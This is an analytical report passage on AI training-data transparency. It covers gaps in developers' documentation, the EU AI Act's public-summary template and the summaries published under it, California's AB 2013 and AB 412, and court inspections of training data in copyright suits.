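The survey by Islam and Zaman has limits. They included only models available for download, which excluded the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and they nearly always required a technical report, which may have excluded the worst-documented open-weight models. The second researcher checked existing scores instead of scoring the documents independently, which makes shared mistakes more likely. A later release could also score lower even if the developer had withdrawn nothing, because Islam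 and Zaman gave no credit for an earlier description of the data when a developer reused the data without saying so.

### Why so much is missing

Corpus size explains few of the gaps these surveys measured. Google's Gemma 7B and Ai2's Olmo 3 7B each trained on about 6 trillion tokens, but the documentation for the first Gemma models met two of the 15 data indicators, and Olmo 3's met 13. A developer can list its five largest sources as quickly for a corpus of 30 trillion tokens as for one of 30 billion. Size matters for questions about individual training documents, such as whether any contain medical records, because nobody can read them all.

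Cost is a more plausible obstacle for a university group than for a company. Gebru and colleagues expected dataset creators to fill in datasheets only if the task fitted into their existing routines, since it always takes time. But a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can afford to pay people to keep records. Documenting a dataset later is more expensive. Bandy and Vincent wanted to compare BookCorpus with everything on Smashwords, but buying the paid books would have cost over $1 million, so they compared only descriptions such as genre and price.

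Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, since a detailed description of a successful data mixture would help competitors copy it. Customers may encourage disclosure. Stanford CRFM found that the four companies selling mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest on the indicators for data, computation and other resources used to build a model. This is weak evidence about business customers in general, because there were only four such companies, one of them IBM. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one.

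The risk of being sued also affects what developers document. When Gebru and colleagues tested their questions with product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions that appeared together in one section. After feedback from outside lawyers, the researchers also replaced direct questions about compliance with regulations with factual ones that would bring out the relevant information without requiring a legal judgment.

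Candid documentation can expose a developer to legal claims. Gao and colleagues stated that Books3, which makes up 12% of The Pile, came from a copy of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. Authors and publishers can learn from such a statement where to look for their work. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion.

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a company is protecting a trade secret or avoiding a lawsuit, because its report omits the same information in either case. Meta's change from seven named sources to "publicly available" ones could have either motive, and Islam and Zaman draw no conclusion about which it was. The motive would matter to anyone seeking more disclosure, because a company worried about competitors might let an auditor inspect its corpus under a confidentiality agreement, while one worried about lawsuits might refuse for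 fear of what the auditor could find.

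## What disclosure laws and court inspection have revealed

Since August 2025, any developer that releases a general-purpose AI model in the European Union has had to publish a summary of its training data. California has had a similar law since January 2026, and American judges have let some copyright holders search developers' training data. The published summaries mostly name broad types of sources and a few well-known datasets. Lawsuits have revealed more specific facts, but only about the works in dispute, and much of what the lawyers saw remains confidential.

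### What the European template requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, following an official template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) divides the template into three parts. In the first, developers identify the model and give general facts about the data, such as its languages and the date of the most recent material. In the second, they list their sources. In the third, they describe how they respected rights holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content. The summary must cover every stage from pretraining to post-training, and the requirement also applies to open-weight models.

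The Commission wanted to protect trade secrets, so the amount of detail depends on the source:

| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of and links to the large ones, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if already public, otherwise a general description |
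| The developer's own crawling | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains |
| Users' data | Whether the developer used it, and which services it came from |
| Synthetic data | Which models generated it |

The template reveals little about size or proportions. Developers choose one of three bands for text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens and Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion would fall in the same band, although the second is nearly 20 times the first. Developers do not have to disclose the data mixture. Open Future, a policy group that had proposed its own blueprint for the template, had asked for exact figures, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* describes the final level of detail as watered down.

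A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. At most 33 text datasets can therefore qualify, however big the corpus is.

Under the stricter rule on domains, developers must rank the domains they crawled by the amount of content they took from each and list the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that crawled 5 million domains would list 500,000 and leave out 4.5 million. The list would probably cover most of the text, because a few sites supply so much of it, but it would probably omit a novelist's personal website. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain.

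The domain rule also applies only to pages that a developer crawled itself or paid someone to crawl. The template treats Common Crawl's archive as a public dataset, so a developer that took all its web text from that archive would have to name Common Crawl but none of the individual websites.

The disclosure rules are also unclear about text that a model has rewritten. Developers must report training on the output of other models, but not using models to "clean or enrich" data. A web page that a model has turned into a tutorial could fit either description.

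Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary. They may leave out facts that are unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, if they state and justify the gaps. They therefore don't have to fill every gap in the records they kept before the law applied.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the developer used particular works.

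### What developers published

The largest developers were slow to comply. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticized major developers for releasing models without meeting even the template's reduced standard. By March 2026, only four providers had published summaries, all for small or open-source models, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). That month, Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI were among the developers that had not published summaries.

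Many more summaries appeared as the enforcement date approached. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, searched for them and graded their quality. By 7 August 2026 it had found 39 and believed another 20 models needed one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

The Lab grades each summary separately for transparency and usefulness. *Methodology* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) defines transparency as whether the information is clear, structured, accurate and consistent, and usefulness as whether it lets people understand the training and act where necessary. Most of the August summaries got a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness.

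None of the developers named the websites they crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but did not say which releases, so an outsider could not look up whether a page was in the data. Some companies, including Mistral, did not identify their crawlers, which makes the crawlers harder for website owners to block. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" measures to filter illegal content, which does not establish that it used them for the model in question. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

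The Lab also had trouble finding the documents. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. Maynard points out in *EU AI Act Training Transparency*, a comparison of published summaries, that there is no official registry. Maynard also found that the summaries clearly distinguish models trained on images, audio and video from those trained only on text, but that the size bands are much less informative.

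The 20 missing summaries are not proven violations. Under the Commission's rules, related models can share a summary if its contents would be identical, and outsiders may not know how two models are related. OpenAI, for example, had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lab describes its analysis as preliminary.

A later tally, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one. The Lab had graded 64 of the summaries for transparency. Of those, 46 got a C or C+ and 15 got a B or better. Most of the 15 came from smaller companies and public or nonprofit projects, and none came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta.

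| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Kolibri-1 | Aleph Alpha | A+ | C+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The size of the corpus does not explain these grades. The Swiss AI Initiative trained Apertus on about 15 trillion tokens, so it falls in the template's top band, as DeepSeek-V4 does. A good record of voluntary disclosure does not guarantee compliance either. IBM did very well on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but the Lab could not find summaries for four of IBM's Granite models.

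These grades come from a single research group that wants stronger disclosure. They measure the documents, not the data, so a developer could get an A for a clear, specific summary that left out a source.

### The Commission's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

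Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Commission might therefore not have contacted a company in this first round if it had published a vague summary and answered the informal questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether the Commission had contacted them.

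If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for not replying. It can also evaluate models and order companies to take specific measures. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These channels may matter more than checks of the forms, because a developer's own staff are among the few people who can tell whether a summary is false.

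### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law lists twelve items, which correspond unevenly to the three audit questions of content, provenance and effect:

| Audit question | Items in the law |
|---|---|
| Content | Number of data points; types of data; whether any is under copyright, trademark or patent; whether it includes personal information; whether it includes aggregate consumer information |
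| Provenance | Sources or owners; whether the developer bought or licensed the data; when it collected the data; how it cleaned or changed the data; whether it used synthetic data |
| Effect | None |
| Other | How the datasets serve the system's purpose; when the developer first used them |

Legislators weakened the bill through amendments. Shen and colleagues found that an early version required "a description" of the datasets, which was reduced to a high-level summary after industry groups objected. Later changes let developers give the number of data points as a general range and exempted some uses, such as operating aircraft.

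The largest companies responded with short, general statements. OpenAI listed publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google published one statement for all its generative AI services, including advertising, Search, YouTube and Gemini, and acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Shen and colleagues judged Anthropic's statement the most detailed of the three because the company tried to cover every item, but they found none of the statements specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

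xAI sued to block the law. It argued that compulsory disclosure would destroy its trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and force it to speak, in violation of the First. The complaint also questioned what consumers would gain from the information and said that competitors would be the real beneficiaries. A federal court in California ruled against the company in March 2026, according to Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. xAI appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments in November 2026.

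xAI's trade-secret argument looks weak given what other companies have published, because a competitor could learn almost nothing from OpenAI's list of four kinds of source. The argument is stronger if the law requires more than OpenAI disclosed. xAI has since published summaries for two of its models under the EU's rules, which require more detail in several respects.

### Listing every work or looking one up

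A second California bill, AB 412, would require developers to document the copyrighted works they train on. Opponents, including the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, object that nobody can compile such a list from a web-scale corpus. Copyright applies to a text as soon as someone writes it, so almost every recent web page has a copyright owner. Most pages do not reliably identify the owner, and the official register contains only works that people have chosen to register.

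The work required is a strong objection to a complete list. Dolma 3 contains billions of web documents, and identifying the owner of each would take far more work than building the corpus. The bill partly addresses this by limiting the duty to registered works that a developer knows it used. It also lets rights owners ask about their own works.

Answering such requests is much easier than compiling a list, because the rights owner supplies the text to look for and an index like infini-gram's can find it quickly. A developer would still need to decide whether quotations from a book, or a version rewritten by a model, count as a match, but this difficulty would arise in a small corpus too.

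### Searching OpenAI's data in court

The New York Times's search of OpenAI's training data shows how hard an inspection can be. The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In autumn 2024, OpenAI gave lawyers for the Times and the New York Daily News two virtual machines (simulated computers running on shared hardware) to search for the newspapers' articles. In a letter to the court on 20 November, the lawyers said they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. One person could read about 3 million tokens in that time, so the inspection depended almost entirely on search programs.

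On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results stored on one of the machines. They recovered most of the files but not the folder structure or the file names. The newspapers' lawyers said that they could no longer tell from the recovered material where OpenAI had used the copied articles to build its models, and that they would have to repeat a week's work. They did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the data deliberately.

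OpenAI disputed this account. It said the newspapers had asked for a change to the machine's configuration that removed the folder structure and some file names from a drive intended for temporary storage. It saw no reason to think any files had been lost.

Whoever was responsible, the accident shows how much an audit depends on provenance records. A copy of an article proves that the text was in OpenAI's files, but the file's name and location help auditors establish which dataset it belonged to and which models trained on it. The lawyers' letter refers to copied articles, so the searches had evidently found some, but the dispute did not produce a public list.

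The lawyers also argued that OpenAI was in the best position to search its own data. Having OpenAI run the searches would have been faster, but the newspapers would have had to trust the company they were suing.

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the court also allowed representatives of the novelists who sued to inspect the training data. Shen and colleagues warn that inspectors in such cases may search only for exact wording when they want to find any use of a work, including paraphrases and translations. They also cite experiments in which language models reproduced a text by combining altered fragments, even though none of its exact word sequences were in the training data. A failed search therefore does not prove that a developer did not use a work.

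Lawsuits can also establish where a developer got its data. In June 2025, in a case that authors brought against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and had separately bought and scanned millions of printed ones. He also distinguished this library from the selections that Anthropic used for training. Tests on a finished model could not have revealed these facts. But a court examines such facts only when someone sues, and a settlement can end the case before a trial makes more of the evidence public.

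### What each level of access can answer

Shen and colleagues divide data transparency into two levels. Level 1 consists of descriptions, either of the dataset (1a) or of its supply chain, such as licences, vendors and the people who labelled the data (1b). Level 2 gives people access to the data. Membership access (2a) lets them ask whether the corpus includes a particular text. Subset access (2b) gives them part of the data, such as a random sample, and full access (2c) gives them all of it. Court inspection can come close to full access, but only for a few people under strict conditions.

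Shen and colleagues then worked out the minimum level that each purpose of transparency requires. The specification gap, the first of three they identify, is the difference between that minimum and what the law demands. The table compares some of their results with the two laws.

| What someone wants to know | Minimum level | EU summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the data include personal information? | 1a | Partly, in general descriptions | Yes |
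| Did the developer license any data? | 1b | Yes | Yes |
| Did the developer use this book or web page? | 2a | Only if the developer volunteers it | No |
| Does the corpus contain these test questions? | 2a | No | No |
| Does the data represent a population fairly? | 2b or 2c | No | No |

Readers can therefore learn broad facts about content and provenance from the summaries, such as whether a model trained on video or on users' conversations. A researcher could find and examine part of the corpus if the developer names the public datasets and versions it used. However, a book's author learns little from a statement that the corpus contains "publicly available" text.

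Neither law requires developers to disclose the evidence needed to judge how the data affected a model. Shen and colleagues point out that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because a developer can correct for a skewed dataset during training or introduce a bias afterwards. An auditor with full access to a corpus would still need to run the kinds of experiment described earlier in this report.

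Better disclosure would not settle what developers may legally do. If a court decides that training on copyrighted books is fair use, an author may have no claim even after learning that a company trained a model on their book.

### Checking whether disclosures are true

The enforcement gap arises when companies have a duty to disclose but no system makes them disclose accurately. Many proposals for AI transparency follow the example of food labels, but Shen and colleagues show that regulators have often failed to check whether those labels are accurate. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped this kind of checking, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Outsiders have no way to check a training corpus from the finished model that is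 comparable to measuring the vitamins in food in a laboratory.

California has even less capacity to enforce its law. AB 2013 does not assign enforcement to any agency. The state's attorney general can probably sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, but the maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs must show that the failure to disclose cost them money, and they cannot collect penalties. A detailed statement could help someone bring a copyright or privacy case that would cost the developer far more. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally choose to break the disclosure law. The EU's fines are large enough to make compliance the rational choice, but only if companies expect the Commission to impose them.

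Cryptography may eventually make some disclosures easier to verify. Before training, a developer would publish a digital fingerprint of its dataset, which commits it to that data without revealing the contents. It would later publish a proof that every training step used only data matching the fingerprint. Shen and colleagues treat this as a research direction, because existing methods need to become much more efficient before developers can use them for large models. Changing even a few words in a document would also produce a different fingerprint, so an author could not find a slightly edited copy of a book by comparing fingerprints.

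The third gap, the impact gap, is that accurate information may still not change what developers do. Most consumers will not read a long description of a corpus, and those who do may find that every capable model was trained on similar material. Companies can also follow the rules in ways that defeat their purpose. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. Google's statement that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material is similarly low-risk and gives rights holders very little information.

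Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosures for journalists, researchers and nonprofits who can interpret them for the public. The AI Accountability Lab already interprets the EU's summaries in this way. It would have more time to examine their contents if the Commission required developers to file them all in one place.

### Why developers made their choices

Orr argues that even a detailed inventory would leave out why a developer chose the data. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run their own crawlers, for example, but outsiders do not know how these crawlers find and prioritise pages. Research on web crawling suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. Published accounts also tend to present dataset construction as an orderly sequence of steps, although in practice developers improvise and revise their choices. Orr is concerned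 that readers of these accounts cannot see which decisions were open to dispute.

The open pipelines support this argument. Li and colleagues chose a text-extraction program partly for its speed, and they defined good text using examples that included popular Reddit posts. Both decisions affected which text the model was trained on, but a list of sources would not show them, and readers can question them only because the developers explained them.

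Orr's criticism applies to some uses of a summary more than others. A photographer who wants to know whether a company used a particular picture needs an answer about that picture, whatever the company's reasons were. California's law already requires developers to explain how their datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned the data, but companies can word these explanations so generally that they reveal little.

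Stated reasons are harder to verify than a list of sources, since a company can invent a respectable one after the fact. Records made while the dataset was being built would be more convincing. Software such as CuratorKIT can log why a program rejected each example, and a developer could keep similar notes on why its staff chose one filter over another. Neither the EU's template nor AB 2013 requires developers to keep or publish such records.
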